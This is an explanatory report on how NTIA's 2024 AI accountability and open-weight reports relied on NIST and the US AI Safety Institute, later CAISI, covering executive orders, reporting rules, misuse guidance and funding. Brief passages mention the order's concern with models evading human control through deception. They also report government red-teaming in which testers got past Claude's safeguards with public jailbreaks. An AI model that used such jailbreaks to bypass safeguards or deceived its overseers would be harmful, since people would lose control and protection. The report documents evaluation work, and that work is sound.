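# How NTIA's AI reports relied on NIST and the US AI Safety Institute

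## How the Commerce Department divided its AI work

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is the agency in the US Department of Commerce that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. It published two reports on artificial intelligence in 2024. The *AI Accountability Policy Report* (27 March) covered the audits, disclosures and tests that would let outsiders check an AI system. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (30 July) covered powerful models that anyone can download. In both reports, NTIA called for standards, model testing and evidence that it could not supply itself. For much of this, it looked to another Commerce agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and to the US AI Safety Institute, which the department had recently set up inside NIST.

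The agencies differ in what they can require. NIST, the government's measurement and standards body, does not regulate, and its AI guidance is voluntary for companies. NTIA recommends policy to the President and the rest of government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel companies to answer its questions. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) decides patent applications, so its guidance shapes how its examiners treat inventions made with the help of AI.

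A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that help determine how it responds to an input. An "open-weight" model is one whose weights anyone can download. Red-teaming is structured testing in which people attack a system to find flaws, such as harmful outputs or openings for misuse. Independent evaluation is a test or audit by someone other than the developer.

### The tasks in Executive Order 14110

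President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its text, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contains dozens of assignments to agencies across the government, most with deadlines counted from the day of signing. Commerce received a large share. The main ones, with the deadlines worked out as dates, were these:

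| Section | Task | Who did the work | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Guidelines for safe AI, benchmarks for evaluating and auditing models, red-teaming guidance | NIST | 270 days (26 July 2024) |
| 4.2(a) | Compulsory reports from developers of the largest models and from owners of large computing clusters | BIS | 90 days (28 January 2024) |
| 4.6 | Public consultation and report to the President on open-weight models | NTIA | 270 days (26 July 2024) |
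| 5.2(c) | Guidance on AI and inventorship, then on other patent questions | USPTO | 120 days (27 February 2024) and 270 days (26 July 2024) |
| 11(b) | Plan for promoting AI standards abroad | Secretary of Commerce, largely through NIST | 270 days (26 July 2024) |

NIST was given the most work. Section 4.1 required it to write companion documents to two of its existing frameworks, start an initiative on benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm (with cybersecurity and biosecurity as named examples), and produce red-teaming guidelines for developers. It also had to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to help make testing environments available. Other sections assigned it work on screening orders for synthetic DNA, on privacy techniques, and on tools for agencies that use AI.

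Much of this concerned "dual-use foundation models", which the order defines as models that are trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and work across a wide range of contexts. Such a model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A model still counts if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. This matters for open weights because a user who has the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

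Section 4.2 was the only one of the five that compelled companies to act. Developers of potential dual-use models had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the weights and how they were protected, and their red-team results. Biden assigned this duty to the Secretary of Commerce, and the department passed it to BIS. Like NTIA, BIS was waiting for NIST's guidance on what made a good test, because companies were to report how their models performed in tests based on that guidance. Until it existed, they had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication.

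Under section 4.6, NTIA had to ask industry, academia, civil society and others about the risks of people fine-tuning open-weight models (training them further) or removing their safeguards, the benefits for research and innovation, and ways to manage both. It then had to send the President a report with policy and regulatory recommendations, but its assignment involved no testing.

USPTO's work has little bearing on the two reports. By October 2024 it had published guidance on patents for AI-assisted inventions, on which AI-related inventions qualify for a patent, and on using AI tools to prepare applications.

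The order's closing provisions made its implementation subject to available appropriations, so the order assigned tasks to agencies without funding them. The provisions also ruled out any right to enforce the order against the government in court, so a company or advocacy group could not sue under it if NIST missed a deadline.

### Two reports, two origins

NTIA began the accountability report more than six months before Biden signed the order. It first published its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) on 13 April, with replies due by 12 June. NTIA asked how policy could support "AI assurance", meaning reliable evidence for outsiders that a system is legal, effective, ethical, safe and otherwise trustworthy. Its questions covered gaps, barriers and whether supposed accountability measures might hide risks instead of reducing them. NTIA cited its role as the President's principal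 adviser on information policy and its experience running public consultations. It received more than 1,400 comments.

That notice already relied on NIST. NTIA took its definition of an AI system and its list of what makes AI trustworthy from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published three months earlier. It also quoted NIST at length on why AI deserves separate scrutiny, because systems learn from data that can change and their failures are hard to detect. Neither the order nor the institute existed yet. By the time NTIA published the finished report, five months after the order, it could also cite the testing and standards work that Biden had assigned to NIST.

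NTIA wrote the open-weight report, by contrast, because section 4.6 of the order required it. On the day of the order, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities* quoted NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, as saying that open-source systems could unleash innovation but also posed "unique risks in terms of potential misuse and harm". NTIA opened its consultation in early 2024 and received 332 comments. It published the report on 30 July, four days after the 270-day deadline.

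NTIA chose the subject of the accountability report and framed it broadly, covering everything from hiring software to chatbots. For the open-weight report, it had a presidential deadline, a defined class of models and a question that depended on what those models could do. Answering that question called for test results, but the US AI Safety Institute, which might produce them, was still being set up.

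### Where the institute came from

The institute appears in none of the assignments described above. In section 4.1, Biden gave the guidelines and testing work to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST. The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board he created was an advisory committee at the Department of Homeland Security. In its release of 30 October, Commerce assigned the technical work on AI safety to "experts at NIST" and did not mention the institute.

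Within days, Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute in the United Kingdom, where they were attending an international summit on AI safety in November 2023. The accountability report dates the institute to February 2024. That date probably marks the start of operations, since Raimondo named the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, that month and launched the consortium of companies, universities and other groups that was to work with it.

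Testimony given between the two dates supports this reading. Saif Khan, a senior adviser to Raimondo, testified before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 13 December 2023. In *Statement of Saif Khan* (Khan, 2023), he described the institute mostly in the future tense, saying that it "will" provide testing environments and "will" develop guidelines. The institute was still launching the consortium.

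Khan's testimony is the clearest account of how the department saw the division of labor. The tasks he listed for the institute closely match section 4.1: guidelines for evaluating models, red-teaming guidance, testing environments and a companion to NIST's framework for secure software. He added guidelines on detecting and labeling AI-made content. BIS would survey developers about how they built advanced models and kept them safe. NTIA would write its two reports, using public comments and its in-house expertise. Khan said Commerce expected the report on open weights to become "a foundational document for future government decision-making".

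Khan told the committee about a plan that went beyond the order. Once Commerce had finished its assigned tasks, it planned to keep the institute as the government's "hub" for work on safe and trustworthy AI, from research and standards to red-teaming and other tests. Because this was a departmental plan, neither adopting it nor later dropping it required Congress. The plan helps to explain why NTIA treated the institute as a natural place for work that would need doing for years. In October 2024 Biden backed the plan in a national security memorandum that put the institute at the center of the government's testing of advanced models.

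### The BIS reporting rule

BIS was the first of the agencies to act, sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. Companies answered the survey, and according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), developers of the most powerful systems had told the department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they owned.

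A single survey could not meet the order's demand for information "on an ongoing basis", so on 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). It would have worked in steps:

- Each quarter, a company would notify BIS by email if it was conducting, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations. The same went for acquiring a cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.
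- BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
- A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The network threshold was three times the order's interim figure of 100 gigabits per second. In addition to the three subjects in section 4.2, BIS proposed to ask for any other information on the safety and reliability of these models, or on risks to national security. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, that all of them were well-resourced technology companies, and that the new respondents would together spend about 5,000 hours a year on compliance.

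The Defense Production Act concerns industrial supply for national defense, not AI safety as such, so BIS had to justify collecting information from AI developers on defense grounds. It reasoned that makers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether enough suitable models existed, whether they were reliable, and whether attackers could steal or disable them. BIS argued that the government also needed warning of dangerous capabilities that adversaries might use. This argument covers red-team results fairly well, but it ties the collection to defense needs. The statute also makes the answers confidential unless the President finds that withholding them would harm national defense. BIS was the only Commerce agency that could demand test results from developers, but it could not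 ordinarily publish them, so they were of little use as public evidence for a report like NTIA's.

BIS took comments on the rule until 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and never finalized. In September 2025, after the order had been revoked, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) still listed it among BIS's rules at the final stage. A 2026 summary of Commerce's regulatory agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not include it among the pending, long-term, completed or withdrawn rules. The firm covered only rules that affect international trade, so the omission does not prove that BIS formally withdrew the rule.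 BIS appears never to have brought the rule into force and has shown no sign of doing so.

### What the revocation ended

President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

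The revocation ended the instructions, so Commerce no longer had a presidential duty to collect reports from developers or keep the thresholds up to date. Unfinished follow-up work also lost its basis. For example, in late October 2024 Commerce had promised that NIST would report within 90 days on its progress with standards abroad, which made the report due about a week after the revocation.

Most of what Commerce had already produced remained in place after the order was revoked. NTIA had finished both reports, which only gave advice and so contained nothing to repeal. NIST's risk framework predated the order. The department had created the institute by its own decision, so it did not automatically end with the order, though the new administration renamed it later in 2025.

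BIS kept its powers too. In the Federal Register, it had based the proposed rule on the Defense Production Act, on Executive Order 13603 (2012), which delegates the President's powers under the act, and on Biden's AI order. Only Biden's order was no longer in force. BIS also has export controls, which do not depend on that order. ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026) reported that Anthropic, a leading developer, took two AI models offline after a BIS export directive, and that Commerce reversed course some weeks later.

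## Setting standards for audits and disclosures

NTIA wrote the accountability report with outsiders in mind: the customers, courts and auditors who would not ordinarily see the test results that BIS collected. The report's principal author, Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, described accountability as a chain with three links:

- Developers, and the organizations that deploy their systems, provide information through documentation, disclosures and access to the system itself.
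- Independent evaluators use that information to audit or red-team the system.
- Regulators, courts and buyers act on what the evaluators find.

Each link depends on the others. For example, a company's disclosures about its training data and its model's weaknesses have little effect if nobody can regulate the company, sue it or take their business elsewhere.

An evaluator can check whether a company's claims about its system are true, or whether the system meets baseline criteria for trustworthy AI. NTIA used NIST's list of attributes as the criteria. A trustworthy system consistently works as intended, is safe, withstands attacks and failures, and protects privacy. People can understand how it works and why it produced a result, and its makers are open about it, are accountable for it, and manage harmful bias.

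### What NTIA wanted from NIST

Goodman made eight recommendations, the first two of which involve NIST. Recommendation 1 was that federal agencies should write guidelines for AI audits and auditors, covering how to design an audit, what to examine, how to judge the results and how to certify auditors. NIST was to supply some of this guidance through its testing and evaluation tasks under Executive Order 14110.

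At a minimum, an audit should test a company's claims about its system's performance, controls and fitness for purpose. Goodman also wanted auditors to apply criteria that did not depend on those claims. They might ask whether the training data came from adequate sources, whether someone with enough authority who was not directly involved in development had reviewed the system, and whether the company reported incidents to a shared database. Most of these items match actions in the playbook that accompanies NIST's risk framework. Where no agreed standard existed, auditors were to disclose their methods and their criteria for independence so that others could check their work.

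Recommendation 2 was to standardize what companies disclose. Companies already used "model cards" and "datasheets", short documents that describe a model or a dataset, and Goodman suggested "nutrition labels" for AI as another format. She backed a NIST-led process to write guidance on baseline disclosures, and proposed that the government ask its suppliers, contractors and grantees to commit to using them. This work didn't need a new law, though one could speed it up.

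### The AI Risk Management Framework

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to write the voluntary framework behind much of the work on audit and disclosure standards. The resulting *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is meant for organizations of any size in any sector. Its first part covers the attributes of trustworthy AI, and its second sets out four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

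"Govern" applies to the whole organization and includes setting policies and assigning responsibilities. The other three can apply to a single system. For example, a bank that screens loan applications with AI would map who could be harmed and how, measure the system's error rates for different groups of applicants, and manage any problems by fixing, restricting or withdrawing the system.

NIST also encourages "profiles" that adapt the framework to a particular field. When NTIA published its report, the Department of Labor's disability employment office was working on one for inclusive hiring. The framework leaves each organization to decide how much risk it will accept. A US–EU roadmap that Goodman quoted describes the framework as neither a compliance mechanism nor a checklist.

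### Doubts about standards

NTIA doubted that the existing system for writing standards could meet the need. Its *Role of Standards* (2024) described AI standards as immature. The field had not agreed on basic terms, and evaluators of foundation models had especially few standards. The accounting firm PwC had pointed out in its comment that, without accepted standards, readers cannot tell from the word "audit" how much work the auditor did or how qualified the auditor was.

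NTIA also worried that standards would lag behind the technology. The main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, usually take about three years to get from a first proposal to a published standard.

Commenters also objected that industry dominates the writing of standards. NTIA wanted civil society groups and people affected by AI to take part, but found that they could struggle even to get access to the documents. It found that eleven standards commenters had cited cost $48 to $223 each, or just over $1,700 in total. Only ISO/IEC members and people with access through a national standards body could read the draft of one standard, on assessing the impact of AI systems. The public could comment only at a later stage.

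### Measuring a risk and limiting it

NTIA's remaining doubt matters most for its reliance on NIST because technical standards often avoid value judgments. A standard can specify how to measure a risk without specifying how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose an auditor finds that a hiring tool wrongly rejects 5% of qualified men and 8% of qualified women. A good standard would explain how to choose test cases, what counts as a wrong rejection and how to report uncertainty, so that a second auditor would get similar figures. But the auditors would still not know whether the three-percentage-point gap was acceptable. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote in its comment to NTIA that a standard for bias audits may have to specify how much variation between groups, if any, an unbiased system can show.

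NTIA saw an advantage in standards that set no limit on acceptable risk, because they are less likely to go out of date. But it concluded that governments, the public and companies building on a system could not tell from compliance with such a standard whether the system's risk was acceptable. Standards bodies hesitate to settle disputes over values and may not be equipped to do so. NTIA therefore wanted separate laws or regulations to set the limits and enforce them.

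Since 2002, NIST has tested the accuracy of commercial facial recognition systems and published the results, which showed that accuracy differed by race and gender. Buyers and legislators could use those findings, but NIST had no power to take an inaccurate product off the market.

NTIA could therefore rely on NIST for audit methods and disclosure formats, which belong to the first two links of the chain, but the consequences in the third link had to come from elsewhere. NIST could recommend a limit, but companies could ignore it unless Congress or a regulator adopted it, an agency wrote it into a contract, or a court used it to judge whether a company had been careless.

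The problem is smaller when an auditor only checks a company's claims, because the auditor can use the claim as the limit. If a company advertises a tool as 95% accurate and an auditor measures 90%, the tool has failed. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has brought cases on this basis against companies that promised reasonable or industry-standard privacy and security measures but did not take them. But a company can protect itself by promising less, so checking claims does not replace baseline criteria.

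### The case for staying voluntary

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, accepted only the first half of NTIA's plan. In *NTIA’s AI Stance Shows a Worrying Tilt Toward Favoring Regulation*, Omaar agreed that companies needed guidance on disclosure and that regulators needed better tools and data, but argued that regulation would push companies to hire auditors and lawyers instead of engineers. Omaar also argued that voluntary frameworks were "more adaptable, dynamic, and effective" at handling risks in a fast-moving field.

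The argument about adaptability is persuasive for test methods, which can become obsolete quickly and would be hard to update if Congress had written them into law. It is less persuasive for limits on risk, because a voluntary framework lets the company that profits from a system decide how much risk is acceptable. Omaar's short statement gave no evidence that voluntary frameworks were more effective. NTIA cited critics of NIST's earlier cybersecurity framework who argued that voluntary guidance gives companies too little reason to comply.

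Goodman recommended that federal policy "not lean entirely on purely voluntary best practices" and that some measures be mandatory, "pegged to risk". She acknowledged the US Chamber of Commerce technology center's estimate that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and other commenters' warnings that compulsory licensing would protect large companies from new competitors. In response, she proposed confining the strictest duties to high-risk systems and, where necessary, delaying them until there were enough competent auditors. She also expected legal requirements to help the auditing field mature. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, gave systems that directly affect physical safety or health as examples of the highest-risk kind, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024).

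The two positions are partly compatible. A law could set the duty and the limit, and refer to NIST for a test method that it could keep up to date. NTIA could not create such a law. The law firm Wiley noted in Wiley Connect's *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation* that NTIA's report had no immediate or direct effect on companies.

### The guidance of April and July 2024

NIST issued four drafts on 29 April 2024, a month after the accountability report. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden’s Executive Order* lists two companions to existing frameworks, a plan for global standards and a document on transparency in digital content, which AI can alter. On 26 July, NIST published final versions of all but the document on digital content, and the institute released its first draft guidance on misuse. U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department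 of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* describes what they contain:

| Document | What a developer should do | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI profile (NIST AI 600-1) | Consider 12 risks, including false output and easier cyberattacks, and choose from just over 200 actions to manage them | Final; NIST still lists it but is revising the framework it accompanies |
| Secure software practices for generative AI (SP 800-218A) | Check training data for poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering, alongside NIST's general guidance on secure software | Final since July 2024 |
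| Plan for global engagement on standards (AI 100-5) | No specific steps; NIST encourages people from more disciplines and countries to help write standards | Final since July 2024 |
| Misuse guidance from the institute (AI 800-1) | Work toward seven objectives, from anticipating misuse to disclosing how the company manages it | Second draft, January 2025; apparently never finalized |

NIST also released Dioptra, free software that lets developers and customers run chosen attacks on a model and measure how much its performance drops. A customer could use it to check a developer's claims, so it comes closer to independent evaluation than most of the guidance, which helps developers manage their own risks. None of the July documents contained certification standards for auditors, which NTIA had included in recommendation 1.

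### Who sets the threshold for misuse?

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), covered deliberate misuse, such as using a model to develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. It left out bias and hallucination, so it would not have helped the auditor of the hiring tool. The institute advised developers to start before building a model, by listing who might misuse it and how, and estimating its capabilities from those of similar models. They would then protect the weights from theft, test for dangerous capabilities and have outside experts try to defeat the safeguards. After release, they would monitor for misuse and publish regular reports on their tests, safeguards and relevant training data. These reports were the closest thing in the July guidance to the baseline disclosures in recommendation 2.

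In its draft, the institute left each developer to decide how much misuse risk was too much. Under Practice 2.1, a developer would weigh the risks against the benefits and set a threshold of unacceptable risk for each kind of misuse. It would release a model only if the risk was within its own tolerance. Two companies could therefore follow the guidance equally well and accept very different risks, which is the gap that NTIA had described in standards generally. But the institute suggested that developers could share their thresholds, which would have let an outsider check each company against its own limit.

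The Center for Data Innovation was much happier with this voluntary approach. In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the think tank commended the institute and asked for improvements, including a mechanism for reporting misuse after a model's release.

The institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump revoked the executive order. Practice 2.1 of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) no longer involves setting thresholds. Developers should instead match a model's expected capabilities to suitable safeguards and consider the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances". They should still record why they judged a release to be within those tolerances, but an outsider would have a less definite limit to check.

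Some other advice also became softer. The first draft recommended that developers rely on red teams of independent outside experts, while the second treated independence as one of several factors in choosing a team. The second draft also dropped the option of canceling a release if a developer could not manage its risk, and mentioned only modifying or delaying it. The institute kept its advice to halt development if the risk of someone gaining unauthorized access to a model became too great.

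The second draft was also more practical. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute added appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks, along with advice for other companies in the supply chain. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other tools already make possible. NIST credited comments from more than 70 experts for improvements to the draft but did not explain the change to thresholds. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed.

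### Standards work since 2025

The risk framework has lasted longer, but it is changing. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST was still working on the revision in mid-2026. The framework's companion profile on generative AI includes misinformation among its risks, so the two documents may no longer match after the revision. Voluntary guidance is easy to adapt, as Omaar argued, so a new administration can change it without asking Congress.

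In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has published mainly on measurement. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it sought comments until 31 March 2026 on voluntary practices for testing language models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. NIST's *New Report* announced a companion publication on statistical methods. CAISI has also collected findings from workshops and earlier research on monitoring AI systems after release. In August, NIST (2026) asked organizations that evaluate AI and people who use their reports, including procurement specialists, to comment on another draft, AI 200-2.

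This work addresses NTIA's complaint that evaluation methods were immature, but it does not provide the legal limits that NTIA thought must accompany standards. The White House finalized a separate voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it to the public by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outside auditors cannot check a developer's tests against the framework until it is public.

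## Building and funding the capacity to test AI models

Auditors need test data, computing power and permission to examine the model, as well as a good method. In recommendations 4 to 7 of the accountability report, Goodman set out what the government should build or fund to make independent evaluation possible at scale, and which evaluations it should require.

### What NTIA wanted built

Recommendation 4 covered people and equipment. Evaluators needed datasets for testing whether a system is fair and effective, and enough computing power to test rigorously. Researchers and regulators needed access to AI systems and their components, with protections for intellectual property, personal data and security. Agencies also had to hire staff who understood both the technology and its social effects. Goodman suggested supporting outside red teams with prizes and bounties.

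Recommendation 5 was for research on testing methods. The main priority was reliable ways to measure what a model can do and where it fails. Goodman also wanted durable watermarks for AI-made content, and tools that let researchers examine parts of a model without exposing private data or the model's most sensitive components.

Much of this depended on Congress, which Goodman asked to support the institute, appropriate funds and establish a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. In a footnote, she mentioned that companies seeking the government's help could pay application fees, but she took no position on the idea. She cited studies of how other agencies use fees, including the Department of Agriculture's charges for inspecting meat and poultry. Meatpackers have to pay because they cannot legally sell most meat without inspection.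 But AI companies could skip a voluntary test they found too expensive, so fees would probably have raised little money unless testing became compulsory.

Under recommendation 6, agencies would require independent evaluations of some high-risk systems, in some cases both before release and periodically afterwards. Some agencies already had the power to do this, while others might need new laws. Goodman accepted that the extra step would slow companies down a little, but saw a possible advantage in the delay because it could give the auditing field "breathing room" to catch up.

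Recommendation 7 was for a body that could work across all sectors. It would keep national registries of high-risk AI systems and of audits, run a database of harmful incidents, and review and certify some systems before release. Goodman wrote that this capacity would be useful "wherever housed", whether in existing agencies or new ones. She did not assign it to the institute, although she mentioned the institute in connection with funding and research.

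The institute would have been poorly suited to certifying models before release, because refusing a certificate is a regulator's decision and NIST does not regulate. Companies might also have been less willing to show unreleased models to a tester that could block their sale.

### Why NIST was a plausible tester

NIST's face recognition tests were a useful precedent. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs they have not seen, which makes it hard for a company to tune its product to the test. NIST gives every product the same task and publishes the results by developer, so a police force or airport can compare them. Companies take part voluntarily, but they have a commercial reason to do so because buyers read the results.

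Large AI models are harder to test in this way. NIST can check whether a face recognition program has correctly matched two photographs because it already knows whether they show the same person. But if a language model explains how to grow a dangerous virus, a specialist has to judge whether the explanation would work. The questions and answers may also be too dangerous to publish. Running a leading model also requires expensive computers, and its developer may refuse to let the weights leave the company.

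NIST therefore had experience designing fair tests and a reputation for neutrality, but it lacked several things on Goodman's list: enough specialists, enough computing power, and the right to demand access to a model.

NIST has since applied the idea of unseen test data to AI more widely. In July 2026 it introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This is close to the supply of test datasets in recommendation 4. It should also help avoid a common weakness of public benchmarks, where a model may have seen the questions and answers during training.

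### The first tests of unreleased models

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, and to collaborate on research into risks and ways to reduce them. This was the access that Goodman had wanted for evaluators, but it covered only two companies and depended on their consent. The institute could send a developer its findings but could not delay a release.

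The institute ran its first two tests jointly with its British counterpart, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then on OpenAI's o1. Both tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The testers also tried to defeat Claude's safeguards. The American team could usually get past the built-in ones with public "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. In the cybersecurity tests, o1 solved some cryptography problems that none of the comparison models had solved.

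Most of the results were comparisons of this kind. They could show that a new model was better at cyberattacks than the models already on the market, but not whether the difference made it unacceptable to release. The two institutes described their findings as preliminary and said they had worked with limited time and resources. They published the Claude results about four weeks after the model's release and the o1 results about two weeks after. The developers could act on the findings before release, but customers and outside researchers could not.

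### From safety institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented this as a break with the past, saying, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Executive Gov, 2025). However, the institute's guidance had always been voluntary, and the department gave CAISI similar duties, including guidance on security and work with industry on voluntary standards. CAISI also stayed inside NIST, which described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems and for joint research (NIST, 2025).

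The main change was in priorities. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House wanted CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks and to look for security flaws and foreign influence in AI systems from rival countries. It also backed new places to test AI and research on evaluation methods, which overlaps with recommendations 4 and 5. NTIA's task was to bring companies and other groups together to help smaller businesses adopt open-weight models. The plan did not include the compulsory evaluations in recommendation 6.

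CAISI continued to seek access to models through agreements with developers. On 6 May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to CIO Dive, but NIST later took the announcement down without explanation. The companies may still be giving CAISI access, since removing the announcement does not end the agreements, but the public has lost an official record of which companies had agreed to testing.

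### The June 2026 order

By then the White House was preparing a separate arrangement for early access to models. Officials and security experts were worried about models that could find software vulnerabilities, especially Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had not been released to the public. On 21 May, President Trump declined to sign a first version of an executive order, saying it "could have been a blocker" to innovation. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Some in the industry had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

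Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
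- The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other officials.
- A developer can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum and end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. Companies do not have to take part. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to require a license or permit for new models, so that part cannot provide the mandatory pre-release review that Goodman had recommended for some high-risk systems.

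The order gives NIST only a small role. The Treasury, NSA and CISA must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, when they design the benchmarks and the voluntary framework. BGR found that even this role was added after the May draft, which did not include Commerce in the equivalent part. NIST is only consulted under the order, although CIO Dive listed it among the agencies that would decide which models the government should see. The NSA's director does not have to consult NIST before designating a model. The order does not mention CAISI or specify who will test a model once the government has access.

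The case for putting the NSA in charge is that it has experience of cyberattacks and can handle classified information, and that a public list of what a model can break into would help attackers. But the order's benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so they leave out biology and the bias and reliability problems that much of the accountability report discusses. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, but it has no duty to publish them, so buyers and courts may never see the results.

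The industry groups that CIO Dive quoted liked the voluntary design, which Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance praised as "a voluntary and phased approach". Critics were more concerned about who would do the work. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology objected to putting the Treasury in charge of another part of the order, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, because neither AI nor cybersecurity is among the department's core competencies.

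### CAISI in late 2026

CAISI has had little stable leadership in 2026. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting head. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as its director two weeks earlier, so he now runs both organizations.

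On 29 September Trump ordered the government to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By late October CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

More important for NTIA's purposes, the center has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. Members of Congress began asking why in August, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

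Critics fear that political officials could change or suppress findings inconvenient for the technology industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could be true. Stronger backing might persuade more companies to share their models, but outsiders would have less reason to trust favorable results, especially if they couldn't read the reports. NIST's face recognition tests are useful to buyers because NIST publishes the results and has no stake in which product performs best.

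Some work linked to the center still reaches the public through a partner. In October, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first from the partnership between Scale and the center. Other evaluators can use a published benchmark, but it does not replace the center's own findings about particular models.

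### The money

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. The Associated Press put this at about one-eighth of the annual budget of the center's British counterpart. At an illustrative $250,000 a year per specialist for pay, benefits and overheads, $10 million would support 40 people and leave nothing for computing power.

Lawmakers have suggested larger amounts. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) covers a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that the committee approved unanimously on 25 June. These are the main figures:

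| Source of the figure | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| H.R. 8516 | $10 million for fiscal 2027 | Introduced on 27 April 2026 |
| Obernolte's separate bill | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Approved by the House Science Committee |
| Obernolte's amendment to his bill | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |

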